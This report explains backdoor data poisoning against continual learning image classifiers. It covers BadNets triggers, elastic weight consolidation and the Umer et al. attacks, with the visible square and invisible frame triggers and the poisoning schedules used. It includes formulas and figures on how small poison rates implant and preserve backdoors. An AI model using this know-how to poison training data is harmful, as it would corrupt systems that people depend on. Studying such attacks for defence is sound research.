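# Backdoor poisoning attacks on continual learners

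## Backdoors, continual learning, and what changes when training does not stop

A backdoor poisoning attack targets a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker adds a few examples that carry both a distinctive mark, called the trigger, and a wrong label. The trained model still labels ordinary inputs correctly, but it gives the attacker's label to inputs that carry the trigger. The learned link between the trigger and the wrong output is called the backdoor.

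Most work on backdoors concerns stationary classifiers, which are trained once on a fixed dataset and then left unchanged. A continual learner trains on a sequence of tasks or batches of data, usually without full access to the earlier ones, which gives an attacker more chances to interfere. The model also keeps changing after the attacker has finished, and researchers disagree about whether these changes gradually remove the backdoor or whether the learner's protection against forgetting preserves it.

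### A backdoor in a model trained once

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which attacks an ordinary neural network that classifies images from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Without the attack, the network classifies 99.5% of the digits correctly. The attack has four steps.

1. The attacker chooses a trigger. In one version it was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, in another a small pattern of bright pixels there. That corner is dark in every clean MNIST image, so no clean image sets off the backdoor by accident.
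2. The attacker picks some training images at random, stamps copies of them with the trigger, changes the labels of the copies (a stamped 7 becomes a "3", say) and adds them to the training set.
3. The network trains on the mixture. It lowers its training error by learning the shapes of digits, and lowers it further by learning that a bright corner pixel overrides the shape.
4. Once the network is in use, the attacker shows it an image with the trigger.

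Gu and colleagues tested all 90 ways of making a network misread one stamped digit as another. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of stamped images. In a harder variant, the network had to label every stamped digit as the next digit up. It failed on 0.56% of stamped images, and its error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the network without a backdoor. Adding more stamped images to the training data made the backdoor more reliable but raised error on clean images, and the attack still worked when stamped images made up only 10% of the data. Some filters in the network's first layer responded specifically to the trigger.

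Two measurements describe such an attack. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the label the attacker chose. Writing f for the model, T(x) for the input x with the trigger added and y* for the attacker's label:

- clean accuracy = share of test inputs with f(x) = y, the true label
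- attack success rate = share of triggered test inputs with f(T(x)) = y*

A good backdoor scores high on both, so the usual check on a new model, accuracy on held-out data, does not expose it.

Some studies report a third figure, accuracy on triggered inputs, which is harder to interpret. Gu and colleagues also attacked a detector of US traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as one of the triggers. When they trained the network to give signs with the square a random wrong label, its accuracy on those signs was 1.3%. But the square also lowered a clean network's accuracy, from 90.0% to 82.0%, because it covered part of the sign. A drop in accuracy on triggered inputs is therefore evidence of a backdoor only if it is larger than the drop the trigger causes in a clean network. The targeted version of the attack avoids this ambiguity. With a yellow square, an image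 of a bomb or an image of a flower as the trigger, the poisoned networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs.

### Poisoning and evasion

Security researchers separate attacks on training from attacks on a finished model. Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020), in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, use the older names for these, causative and exploratory attacks. A causative attack, or poisoning, puts malicious data into the training set. An exploratory attack, or evasion, exploits mistakes that the trained model already makes by altering an input until the model misclassifies it.

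A backdoor attacker has to plant examples during training and later put the trigger on the inputs that matter. Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, object that attackers of continual learners generally cannot manipulate inputs at test time, and they design poison that works without a trigger. The strength of this objection depends on the application. Anyone can put a sticker on a stop sign. Gu and colleagues did so near their office, and the poisoned network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. But someone who can supply training images to a hospital may be unable to mark the scans of later patients.

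Backdoors are one type of poisoning. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them from indiscriminate poisoning, which aims to lower accuracy everywhere, and targeted poisoning, which aims at particular test inputs. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) classifies backdoor attacks by features such as the stage at which the attacker injects the backdoor, the type of trigger and the labelling. A clean-label attack alters the images but leaves their labels correct, so a person who checks the labels against the images finds nothing wrong.

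### Continual learning and catastrophic forgetting

Companies commonly retrain large networks from scratch when new data arrive, despite the expense, because a network trained only on the new data rapidly loses what it knew. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) traces the discovery of this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, to the end of the 1980s. Hinton and colleagues had speculated in 1986 that the many small parameter changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) found instead that even a little training on new data wiped out much of the old learning.

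A network forgets its first task because training on a second moves the parameters towards values that suit the second task, and nothing holds them near the values that suited the first. The network has enough capacity for both tasks, since it can learn both if their examples are mixed together during training.

Freezing a model's parameters would prevent forgetting, but it would also prevent learning. Researchers call this tension between retaining old knowledge (stability) and acquiring new knowledge (plasticity) the stability-plasticity dilemma. Average accuracy can hide it, because a model with 0% accuracy on its first task and 100% on its second has the same average as a model with the figures reversed. Researchers therefore also track how accuracy on each old task changes during training. It is useful to track backdoors in the same way, because a single measurement at the end of training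 cannot show whether a weak backdoor was never properly learned or was learned and then lost.

### Three settings

Two studies can train a network on the same images in the same order, such as the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9, and still pose very different problems if the model receives different information at test time. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) divides the field on this basis. van de Ven and Tolias first set out the scheme in *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (2018).

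- In **task-incremental learning**, someone names the task at test time. The model hears that the image comes from the first pair and only has to choose between 0 and 1.
- In **domain-incremental learning**, nobody names the task, and the model does not need to work it out, because every task has the same possible answers. Here it would say whether the digit is the first or second of its pair, which amounts to even or odd.
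- In **class-incremental learning**, the model has to work out the task along with the class. It sees an image and chooses among all ten digits.

X is the set of inputs, C the set of tasks, and Y the set of labels within a task. The model must learn a function from X × C to Y in the task-incremental setting, from X to Y in the domain-incremental setting, and from X to C × Y in the class-incremental setting.

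*Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) shows how much this matters on the digit sequence. The table gives the paper's figures for average accuracy over all five tasks at the end of training, in per cent. EWC (elastic weight consolidation) limits changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, and ER (experience replay) mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the training data for new ones.

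| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| ER, 100 stored images per class | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| All data at once | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

A model that knows only the two most recent digits gets an accuracy of about 20% in the last column. In that setting, EWC forgets nearly everything it learned earlier even without an attack, so an attack that makes it forget the first task proves very little. In *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, Umer and Polikar (2022) therefore tested methods of this type only on simpler problems, where they do retain old tasks.

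The setting also determines how a backdoor can affect tasks other than the one whose training data the attacker poisoned. In domain-incremental learning, all tasks share one set of labels, so a model can give a false label learned in one task as its answer in any other. Task-incremental models usually have separate output units for each task, so the attacker's label may not exist among another task's outputs, and the backdoor can affect that task only through the layers the tasks share.

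### Three families of methods

Regularization methods train the model to minimise its error on the current task plus a penalty for departing from what it learned before. EWC and synaptic intelligence (SI) penalise changes to parameters, with larger penalties for parameters that were important for earlier tasks. Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the model's outputs on the current task's images.

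Replay methods train on old and new examples together. Experience replay, A-GEM and iCaRL store a few real examples, while deep generative replay (DGR) trains a second network to generate imitations of old examples. The methods use these examples in different ways. A-GEM, for instance, blocks updates that would raise the error on its stored examples, rather than adding that error to the objective.

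The third family gives each task its own parameters, either by adding new modules to the network or by activating a different subset of its units for each task. If later tasks cannot change those parameters, the network does not forget the earlier task. The simplest versions must be given the task's identity at test time, so they work only in the task-incremental setting.

The boundaries between the families are not fixed. In 2019, van de Ven and Tolias classed LwF as a replay method because it trains the model on current images labeled by the model's older version. The 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues classes it as regularization, as does this report.

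### The benchmarks, and what "streaming" means

Nearly all the tests use a few small image collections, which researchers turn into sequences of tasks by either transforming the images or dividing up the classes. Permuted MNIST shuffles the pixels of every digit, with one fixed random shuffle per task, and rotated MNIST turns the digits by a different angle for each task. Both keep the same ten labels throughout. Split MNIST, the sequence of digit pairs described above, divides up the classes. Split SVHN does the same with digits from photographs of house numbers, and split CIFAR-10 with ten classes of small colour pictures of animals and vehicles.

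These sequences differ in how much consecutive tasks have in common. The images in two rotated MNIST tasks are visibly related, whereas permuted MNIST shuffles the pixels so thoroughly that little visual structure carries over. In 2022, van de Ven and colleagues reported that researchers no longer often used permuted MNIST because they considered it too artificial. However, much of the early evidence on backdoors comes from it.

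Papers on these attacks often describe data as arriving in a stream, which can be misleading. "Stream" usually means a sequence of tasks with known boundaries and repeated passes over each task's data, and seldom means a single pass over individual examples. Van de Ven and Tolias trained a network on each split MNIST task for 2,000 steps of 128 images. Each task has about 12,000 images, so they used each image roughly 21 times. Pawlak and colleagues made 200 passes over each task of split CIFAR-10.

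A separate literature covers stricter conditions. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, call the usual arrangement "batch" continual learning. They contrast it with online continual learning, where examples come in small groups and the model gets only a few training steps on each, and with streaming machine learning, where the model sees each example once. The review *Online Continual Learning* (2025) also defines online continual learning by a single pass over the data. *Streaming Continual Learning for Unified Adaptive Intelligence in Dynamic Environments* (2026) points out another difference: continual learning research assumes an abrupt change with every new batch, while a streaming system has to detect for itself that the data have changed.

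The number of passes over the training data matters a good deal for an attacker. Suppose 1% of the images in a split MNIST task, about 120, carry the trigger. Over 2,000 training steps, the network trains on these images about 2,500 times in total, compared with 120 times in a single pass. Success under repeated passes is therefore weak evidence that the attack would work on a system that trains on each example only once.

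### Earlier attacks on online learners

A few researchers studied poisoning in models that update after every example before anyone attacked a continual learner with a backdoor. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, considered binary linear classifiers. Their attacker knows the whole data stream in advance, including its order, and can alter at most K examples. They distinguished a semi-online case, where only the final classifier matters, from a fully-online case, where the attacker wants to do damage at every step.

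Order is what makes the problem new. In ordinary training on a fixed dataset it hardly matters which example comes first. In an online learner with weights w, step size η and loss ℓ, each example produces one update,

w(t+1) = w(t) − η(t) · [∇ℓ(w(t), x(t), y(t)) + ∇Ω(w(t))],

where Ω is a term that keeps the weights small. A change to one example alters every set of weights that comes after it. By the chain rule, its effect on the final weights is its immediate effect multiplied by one factor for each later update. If Ω is (c/2)‖w‖², each factor equals I − η(t)·(H(t) + cI), with I the identity matrix and H(t) the curvature of the loss at that step. For a convex loss and a modest step size, these factors shrink whatever they multiply, and later clean data gradually erase the poison. As the step size falls towards zero, the factors approach the identity and the erasing stops.

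Wang and Chaudhuri's experiments fit this picture. They found that learners are more susceptible when their step size decays quickly, and also in the semi-online case. One of their strategies, "teach-and-reinforce", alters a block of examples at the start and then others at regular intervals to reinforce the effect. Whether later training preserves or removes what an attacker planted is thus already a question for linear models, where algebra can largely answer it. In deep networks the loss is not convex, so the answer has to come from experiments.

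Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, dropped the assumption that the attacker can see the future. Their attacker watches the stream and the model and alters each example as it arrives, trading off how close the model gets to the attacker's target state against how much the examples change. At every step, the attacker estimates the data distribution from the examples so far, plans several moves ahead, makes the first move and then plans again. The paper gives a backdoor as one possible goal. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, for a stream drawn from finitely many possible examples, the attacker's loss from not knowing the distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as it sees n examples, so the protection this gives the learner fades over time.

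Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied four standard defences and worked out conditions under which each permits or resists rapid poisoning. Against a weaker, more realistic attacker, the outcome depended on how easy the learning problem was.

None of this transfers directly to continual learning. Both attack studies draw every example from one unchanging distribution. Kang and colleagues point out that this conflicts with continual learning, in which the distribution changes from task to task. Even an accurate estimate of the data so far may be useless to an attacker on the next task.

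### The two attack settings compared

The target task is the task on which the attacker wants the model to fail. A stationary classifier has only one task, so the target task is also the poisoned task. In continual learning the two can be different tasks, and most of the other differences between the settings follow from this.

| | Stationary classifier | Continual learner |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker can act | Before or during the single training run | During any task, including one that arrives long after the target task |
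| Poisoned and target task | The same | May differ: poison in the fifth task can aim at the first |
| Change of distribution | Stamped training and test images normally come from the same source | The images, and sometimes the classes, differ; the trigger may be all they share |
| What the attacker must know | Anything from a share of the data to control of the whole training process | Anything from the data of one task to several tasks and the current model; future tasks are often unknown |
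| Poison rate | A share of the whole dataset | A share of one task, which may be small |
| Later training | None, unless someone adapts the model | Every new task changes the model and may weaken the backdoor or leave it intact |

Umer and Polikar regard the attacker's freedom to choose when to poison the data as critical, because a defender who knows which task needs protection still does not know which data to inspect. They also explain that the attack is less certain to succeed when the poisoned and target tasks differ, because the model has to respond to the trigger against an unfamiliar background. In an ordinary backdoor attack, training and test images come from the same distribution, so a test image with the trigger closely resembles the poisoned images the model has seen. A backdoor spreads forward if it works on tasks learned after the poisoned one, and backward if it works on tasks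 learned before it.

The attacker also has to choose the poison early. Kang and colleagues stress that an attacker can alter a task's data only while that task is current, before later tasks exist. Methods that tune poison by calculating its effect on the finished model therefore lack the data they need. This most affects attackers who need finely adjusted poison. An attacker who stamps the same square on every image doesn't have to predict later training, although the attack still depends on the model continuing to react to the square.

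Published attacks vary widely in how much they assume the attacker knows. Pawlak and colleagues compared six earlier poisoning attacks on continual learners, some with triggers and some without, and found that four assume access to the data of several tasks and four assume access to the model. They call such assumptions unrealistic. They count the 2020 attack by Umer and colleagues among those that assume access to several tasks, although one of its scenarios poisons a single task.

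Umer and Polikar present their attack as less demanding than conventional backdoors, which they say need many stamped examples and sometimes access to the model's parameters. The contrast depends partly on which conventional attack they compare theirs with. In *BadNets*, the attacker is a company that runs the user's entire training process and can change anything in it. Poisoning a fixed dataset requires less control than that. *BadNets* also reports that stamping 10% of the images was enough, but not that a smaller share would fail.

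Poison rates are hard to compare across the two settings for another reason. Poisoning 1% of one split MNIST task changes only 0.2% of all the training images, but the learner trains on one task at a time, so one in every hundred examples it sees during that task is poisoned. Pawlak and colleagues point out that a single supplier of data can rarely corrupt a large part of a big fixed dataset, but could corrupt most or all of one small task. Defences that look for a few odd examples among many good ones then become unreliable.

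The effect of later training is the least settled of these differences. In an early experiment reported in *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues took a poisoned network for US traffic signs and retrained it on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a network retrained from an unpoisoned original scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor had partly survived the change of task. But the experiment retrained only the upper layers and kept the lower ones fixed, including the neurons that responded to the trigger. Many continual learners keep adjusting all their layers with each new task, so this result is weak evidence about whether a backdoor would survive in them.

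There are reasons to expect a backdoor to persist, meaning to survive later training on clean data, and reasons to expect it to fade. Umer and colleagues argue that a method designed to retain old knowledge will also retain false knowledge, since it cannot distinguish the two. Replay could even reinforce the backdoor. *Amnesia* (2026), a study of attacks on replay, notes that stored poison can return to training repeatedly. But research on forgetting suggests that the backdoor could fade, because clean data from later tasks do not reinforce the network's response to the trigger. Continual learning methods may also protect that response only weakly, because stamped images make up so little of what a regularization method measures or a replay method stores. Researchers should therefore measure persistence separately for each method.

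The defender cannot simply let the learner forget its past training. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) describes a learner that must retain earlier tasks, adapt to the current one and avoid fitting corrupted labels, using only the current task's data. If the defender discovers the backdoor three tasks later, the poisoned images may no longer exist.

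## The first attack: a visible square against elastic weight consolidation

In February 2020, Umer and colleagues published the first backdoor attack on a continual learner. They attacked elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a popular regularization method, using a small visible square as the trigger. The attacker wanted the network to fail on the first task it had learned. In one version of the attack, the attacker tampered only with the training data for the last task.

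### How EWC protects an old task

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced EWC. It relies on the observation that a large network can solve a task equally well with many parameter settings. Some setting that solves a new task therefore probably lies close to the one that solved the old task, and EWC keeps training near the old setting to find it.

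The method follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a network with parameters θ learns task A from data D_A and then task B from data D_B. The probability of the parameters given both datasets satisfies

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B).

The first term on the right is the ordinary training loss on task B with its sign reversed. The last does not depend on θ. Everything the network needs to keep from task A is therefore in the middle term, the distribution of plausible parameters after task A. Nobody can compute that distribution exactly for a deep network, so EWC approximates it with a bell curve for each parameter, centred on the value θ*_A that the parameter had at the end of task A. The logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic, so finding the most probable parameters amounts to minimising

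L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ_i F_i · (θ_i − θ*_A,i)².

Here L_B is the loss on the new task, λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one, and F_i measures how important parameter i was for task A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each parameter back toward its old value, with stiffer springs on the parameters that matter more. When they used the same penalty strength for every parameter, the network largely remembered the first task but could not learn the second properly.

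F_i comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's output reacts to a small change in each parameter:

F_i = average over old inputs x of E_y[(∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θ_i)²],

where y follows the network's own predicted probabilities. Near a minimum of the loss, this equals the loss's second derivative. A large F_i therefore means that moving the parameter would quickly raise the error on the old task. With more than two tasks, the original version of EWC adds one penalty for each earlier task.

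EWC works well when someone names the task at test time. In that setting, van de Ven and Tolias trained networks on ten permuted MNIST tasks, and final accuracy averaged 94.7% with EWC and 81.8% without it. Umer and colleagues used the same setting and code, so ordinary forgetting cannot explain a collapse in accuracy on the first task.

"EWC" covers several slightly different methods. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five ways of calculating F. On split CIFAR-10, the exact calculation gave 84.9% accuracy and a common shortcut gave 83.4%, compared with 69.5% without EWC. On split MNIST, all five performed about equally well at their best λ, but that λ was orders of magnitude larger for the shortcut than for the exact calculation. An attack that succeeds against one implementation, with one value of λ, may not work as well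 against another.

### Adding the poison

Let D_t be the clean data of the current task t, and B_t the attacker's images, which carry the trigger and a false label. The network then minimises

L(θ) = L_t(D_t ∪ B_t; θ) + (λ/2) · Σ_i F_i · (θ_i − θ*_i)².

Only the first term has changed. The attacker does not need to know the parameters, the Fisher information or λ. The penalty measures distance from the old parameter values, and the network can often learn to respond to a trigger without moving the parameters that the penalty protects.

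In the network's first layer, the gradient for a weight that connects pixel k to a hidden unit is the pixel's brightness x_k multiplied by a factor from the layers above. If the pixel was dark in every earlier image, the gradient was always zero, so F for that weight is also zero and EWC doesn't penalize changes to it. The network can therefore learn a first-layer detector for a trigger on pixels that clean images never use, such as the corners in split MNIST, without incurring a penalty. Permuted MNIST has fewer such pixels, because each new shuffle moves parts of the digits to positions that were dark before.

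Umer and colleagues argue that EWC helps the network retain the backdoor. When the poisoned task ends, EWC stores the current parameters, which now encode whatever the network learned about the trigger, and calculates their importance. In later tasks, the penalty resists changes to these parameters just as it resists changes to those that encode the shapes of digits.

The argument correctly identifies what EWC protects, but says little about how strongly. F is an average over the training data. If 1% of the images carry the trigger, then

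F_i ≈ 0.99 · F_i(clean images) + 0.01 · F_i(triggered images).

A parameter that matters only for triggered images therefore gets about a hundredth of the stiffness it would have if every image depended on it. A parameter that clean images also rely on gets much more, so the backdoor is best protected where it shares parameters with the real task.

EWC's protection of the backdoor also depends on how confidently the network has learned the trigger, because the better the network fits an example, the less that example adds to the protection. If the network gives the attacker's label a probability p, the Fisher information for that label's output score, before the network converts scores into probabilities, is p(1 − p). This is 0.09 when p is 0.9, but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) treats this as a flaw in EWC and corrects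 it by reversing the signs of the output scores when calculating importance. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) traces the problem to the size of the loss gradient at the network's output and proposes a more general correction. Both corrections are meant to protect clean knowledge better, but by the same logic they could also better protect a well-learned backdoor.

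*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2025) provides some direct evidence that a network's parameters change relatively little under EWC. A measure of parameter change across split MNIST tasks averaged 3.93 for EWC and 9.52 for the replay method A-GEM. Small changes can still remove a weakly protected backdoor. The 2020 experiments cannot show whether this happens, because every version of the attack poisons the final task.

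### Five tasks and three schedules

The experiments used sequences of five tasks from permuted MNIST and split MNIST. The network had two hidden layers of 400 units each, and the trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel square. Poisoned images made up 1% of the training data in each task the attacker tampered with. That is about 600 images in a permuted MNIST task, which uses all 60,000 training images, and about 120 in a split MNIST task.

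The target was always Task 1. Umer and colleagues varied how long the attack lasted:

- The **sustained** attack poisoned the data task after task.
- The **short-term** attack poisoned fewer tasks.
- The **acute** attack poisoned only the last task.

After training, they put the square on a chosen share of Task 1's test images and measured accuracy on the whole test set. With half the images tagged, accuracy on permuted MNIST was 68.6% after the sustained attack, 90.4% after the short-term attack and 91.4% after the acute one. On split MNIST, it was about 75% to 76% for all three attacks.

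These figures understate what the trigger did, because half the images did not carry it. Accuracy on the tagged images alone is easy to recover. Let q be the share of images with the square, A_0 the accuracy with no images tagged, A_q the accuracy on the mixture and a the accuracy on tagged images alone. Then

A_q = (1 − q) · A_0 + q · a, and so a = (A_q − (1 − q) · A_0) / q.

The following calculation is this report's own. It assumes that the tagged half of the test set is about as difficult as the other half. On permuted MNIST, A_0 was about 0.98. For the sustained attack,

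a = (0.686 − 0.5 × 0.98) / 0.5 ≈ 0.39,

and for the acute attack,

a = (0.914 − 0.5 × 0.98) / 0.5 ≈ 0.85.

| Schedule | Permuted MNIST, half the images tagged | Permuted MNIST, tagged images only (calculated) | Split MNIST, tagged images only (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained | 68.6% | about 39% | about 54% |
| Short-term | 90.4% | about 83% | about 54% |
| Acute | 91.4% | about 85% | about 54% |

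Umer and colleagues describe the attacker as taking control of the model. That description is reasonable for the sustained attack on permuted MNIST, after which the network misclassified about three in five tagged digits. After the acute attack, it still classified 85% of them correctly, so "complete control" would be an overstatement. Even the 13-point gap between tagged and untagged images may exaggerate the backdoor's effect, because it includes any errors the square would cause in an unpoisoned network.

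### Why 54% can be a complete success

The network got 54% of tagged images right under the attack on split MNIST and 39% under the sustained attack on permuted MNIST. This doesn't show that the attack on split MNIST was weaker, because the two benchmarks have different numbers of classes. If a backdoor makes the network give every tagged image the same label, the network is still right whenever that label is correct. When classes are equally common, a perfect attack therefore leaves about 50% accuracy on split MNIST, which has two classes, and 10% on permuted MNIST, which has ten.

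The exact figure fits this explanation well. The standard MNIST test set contains 980 zeros and 1,135 ones, the two digits in Task 1. If the tagged images were a random sample of both digits, a network that classified all of them as "1" would score 53.7%.

That match does not prove that the attack worked perfectly, because a network that guessed at random on tagged images would also score 50%. Unlike attack success rate, accuracy cannot distinguish random errors from errors in the direction the attacker chose. Umer and Polikar (2021), in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, partly solved the problem by tagging only test images whose true label differed from the attacker's, so that every success counted as an error. The attacker's class, which was left untagged, still kept overall Task 1 accuracy at around 10% with ten classes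 and just under 50% with two.

We can compare the two benchmarks on a common scale if we assume that all the errors the trigger causes go to one label. On permuted MNIST, 39% accuracy on tagged images would then mean that the square determined the answer for about two-thirds of them, and 85% accuracy would mean that it did so for about 15%. On split MNIST, 54% accuracy would mean that it did so for nearly all of them. The evidence that poisoning 1% of a single task is enough to compromise the network therefore comes mainly from split MNIST.

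Umer and colleagues noticed that the acute attack did slightly more damage there than the longer ones, although it poisoned only one task. They attribute this to the acute attack linking the square to a single false label. Each split MNIST task has its own pair of digits, so an attacker who poisons several tasks links the same square to a different false label each time.

The explanation is plausible, but the difference may not need it. Accuracy on untagged Task 1 images was 96.4% in the acute attack, compared with 98.6% and 98.3% in the other two. That gap is large enough to account for the lower score on the mixture. On tagged images alone, the three attacks did about the same damage. For the acute attack, for example, a mixed accuracy of about 75% gives

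a = (0.75 − 0.5 × 0.964) / 0.5 ≈ 0.54.

The slightly lower accuracy on clean images could be a side effect of the attack or ordinary variation between training runs. Van de Ven and Tolias ran EWC on split MNIST 20 times, and their reported standard error implies that average accuracy varied by about one percentage point from run to run. Accuracy on a single task would probably vary more.

### Why the acute attack was weak on permuted MNIST

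Poisoning only the last task worked well on split MNIST and poorly on permuted MNIST, probably because of the network's design and the differences between tasks. In the task-incremental setting, each task has its own output units, so the poison in Task 5 can affect Task 1 only by disturbing the hidden layers that both tasks use. A disturbance that consistently favours one answer is enough to control the result in split MNIST, where each task has two possible answers, whereas in permuted MNIST, where each has ten, it has to outweigh the evidence favouring the right digit over nine alternatives.

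Permuted tasks may also share less of the network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the Fisher information of pairs of tasks and found that heavily shuffled tasks relied on largely different weights in the early layers but still shared the layers nearest the output. If the network learns to respond to the square among Task 5's shuffled pixels, that response may therefore connect only weakly to the features it uses for Task 1. The sustained attack trained the network on the square under several different shuffles, which could explain why that attack was so much stronger.

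A later result fits this account. When Umer and Polikar poisoned only the last of five rotated MNIST tasks, a network trained with EWC gave the attacker's label to nearly all tagged images of Task 1. Its overall accuracy on that task fell to about 10%, and nearly all the correct answers came from the one class they had left untagged. Unlike in the earlier experiment, all tasks shared the same ten output units and their images looked alike. The trigger was also different, so we can't tell from this comparison which change mattered most.

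### Overridden or forgotten?

Umer and colleagues call the result "targeted forgetting". Researchers usually measure forgetting as the accuracy on a task right after the network learns it minus the accuracy on that task after later ones, a convention described in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (2023). By that measure, the network forgot very little on untagged test images. It still correctly classified about 98% of those from Task 1 on permuted MNIST and 96% to 99% on split MNIST.

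Umer and colleagues also say that the attacker can control the amount of forgetting by tagging more or fewer of the test images. By the equation for A_q, measured accuracy after the sustained attack on permuted MNIST falls linearly from 98% to 39% as q rises from 0 to 1. This drop comes entirely from the changing mixture of test images, since the network's parameters stay the same.

*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) defines forgetting as the loss of information from a learner's earlier state when an update changes it, and separates this from a fall in performance. After the attack, the network still has the information it needs to recognise a Task 1 digit, since it usually gives the right answer when the square is removed from the image. A defender of the original wording could reply that the network did lose the ability to read digits with a square on them. Before the poisoning, it could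 presumably read most Task 1 digits with a small square, and afterwards it often could not, but only that particular ability was lost.

Apparent forgetting in other studies usually takes more work to reverse. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes models whose accuracy on an old task collapsed within 150 steps of training on a new one. Retraining on half of the old task's data restored accuracy to nearly 100% at that point, and to 96% at the end of the new task. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) notes that a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity can often solve old tasks that the network itself no longer solves. The backdoored network needs no retraining or extra classifier, because its own outputs are correct whenever the trigger is absent.

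The backdoor is better described as overriding what the network has learned about the correct class. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners*, describe a competition in which the answer for an image with the trigger depends on whether the learned response to the trigger or the ordinary evidence for the correct class is stronger. This also accounts for partial successes such as the acute attack on permuted MNIST, after which the network still classified most tagged images by the digit's shape.

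Testing on old, clean images would reveal forgetting but would miss this backdoor. Retraining on those images would restore lost knowledge but might not remove the backdoor, because none of them contain the square. Retraining on correctly labelled images with the square could remove it, but the defender would need to know what the trigger looked like.

The abstract of Umer's 2023 dissertation, *Adversary Aware Continual Learning*, still uses the original wording, describing a hidden pattern that causes "deliberate forgetting of a specific class at test time". *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) instead classes the 2020 attack as a targeted backdoor, separate from poisoning that lowers a model's general performance. Other attacks do erase old knowledge, and they reduce accuracy on unaltered images. "False memory", the other term in the 2020 paper's title, suits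 the backdoor better because the network has learned something untrue about the square while keeping what it had learned about the digits.

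## Invisible triggers and attacks on generative replay

The 2020 attack used a visible square as its trigger and targeted only one continual learning method. In 2021, Umer and Polikar replaced the square with a frame too faint to see and attacked five methods, two of which train on artificial copies of old data. They poisoned every task after the first. In 2022, they poisoned only the last task and also tested the attack on colour images. In both papers, the attacker tries to make the model fail on Task 1 without changing that task's training data, and poisons 1% of the data in each attacked task.

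### A frame too faint to see

The trigger adds 0.03 to each pixel in a five-pixel-wide band around the edge of an MNIST image. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so the change is about 8 grey levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Most pixels near the edge of a clean image are 0. The tagged image is x + r, where x is the clean image and r is 0.03 in the band and 0 elsewhere.

A uniform band would show up more easily on a colour photograph, so the 2022 method differs slightly. The attacker copies the image, sets the band in the copy to 1, and adds the copy to the original with a weight of ε = 0.01. A pixel with value v becomes v + 0.01 inside the band and 1.01v elsewhere. The band therefore stands out most against dark edges and disappears against pure white ones. People can see the band at ε = 0.1.

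A person cannot tell 0 from 0.03 on a screen, but the network receives the numbers themselves. Each hidden unit in the first layer multiplies every pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, so a tiny change counts if enough pixels share it. In a 28-by-28 image, the band contains 28² − 18² = 460 pixels. If a unit gives each of them the weight w, the frame changes its input by

460 × 0.03 × w = 13.8w,

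while a fully white 3-by-3 square would change it by only 9w.

The frame is harder to learn than to detect. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the pixel's brightness, so one step of plain gradient descent raises the unit's response in proportion to the sum of the squared pixel values. That sum is 0.41 for the frame and 9 for the white square, so the unit learns the frame about 22 times more slowly. Van de Ven and Tolias used the Adam optimiser in *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning*. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, which removes much of this handicap.

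The frame also has the advantage of being the same in every tagged image, always paired with the same false label, while the handwriting varies. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes research that attributes the success of backdoors largely to shortcuts of this kind. In that account, triggered images form clusters well apart from clean images in the network's internal representation, although some newer attacks are designed to avoid this separation.

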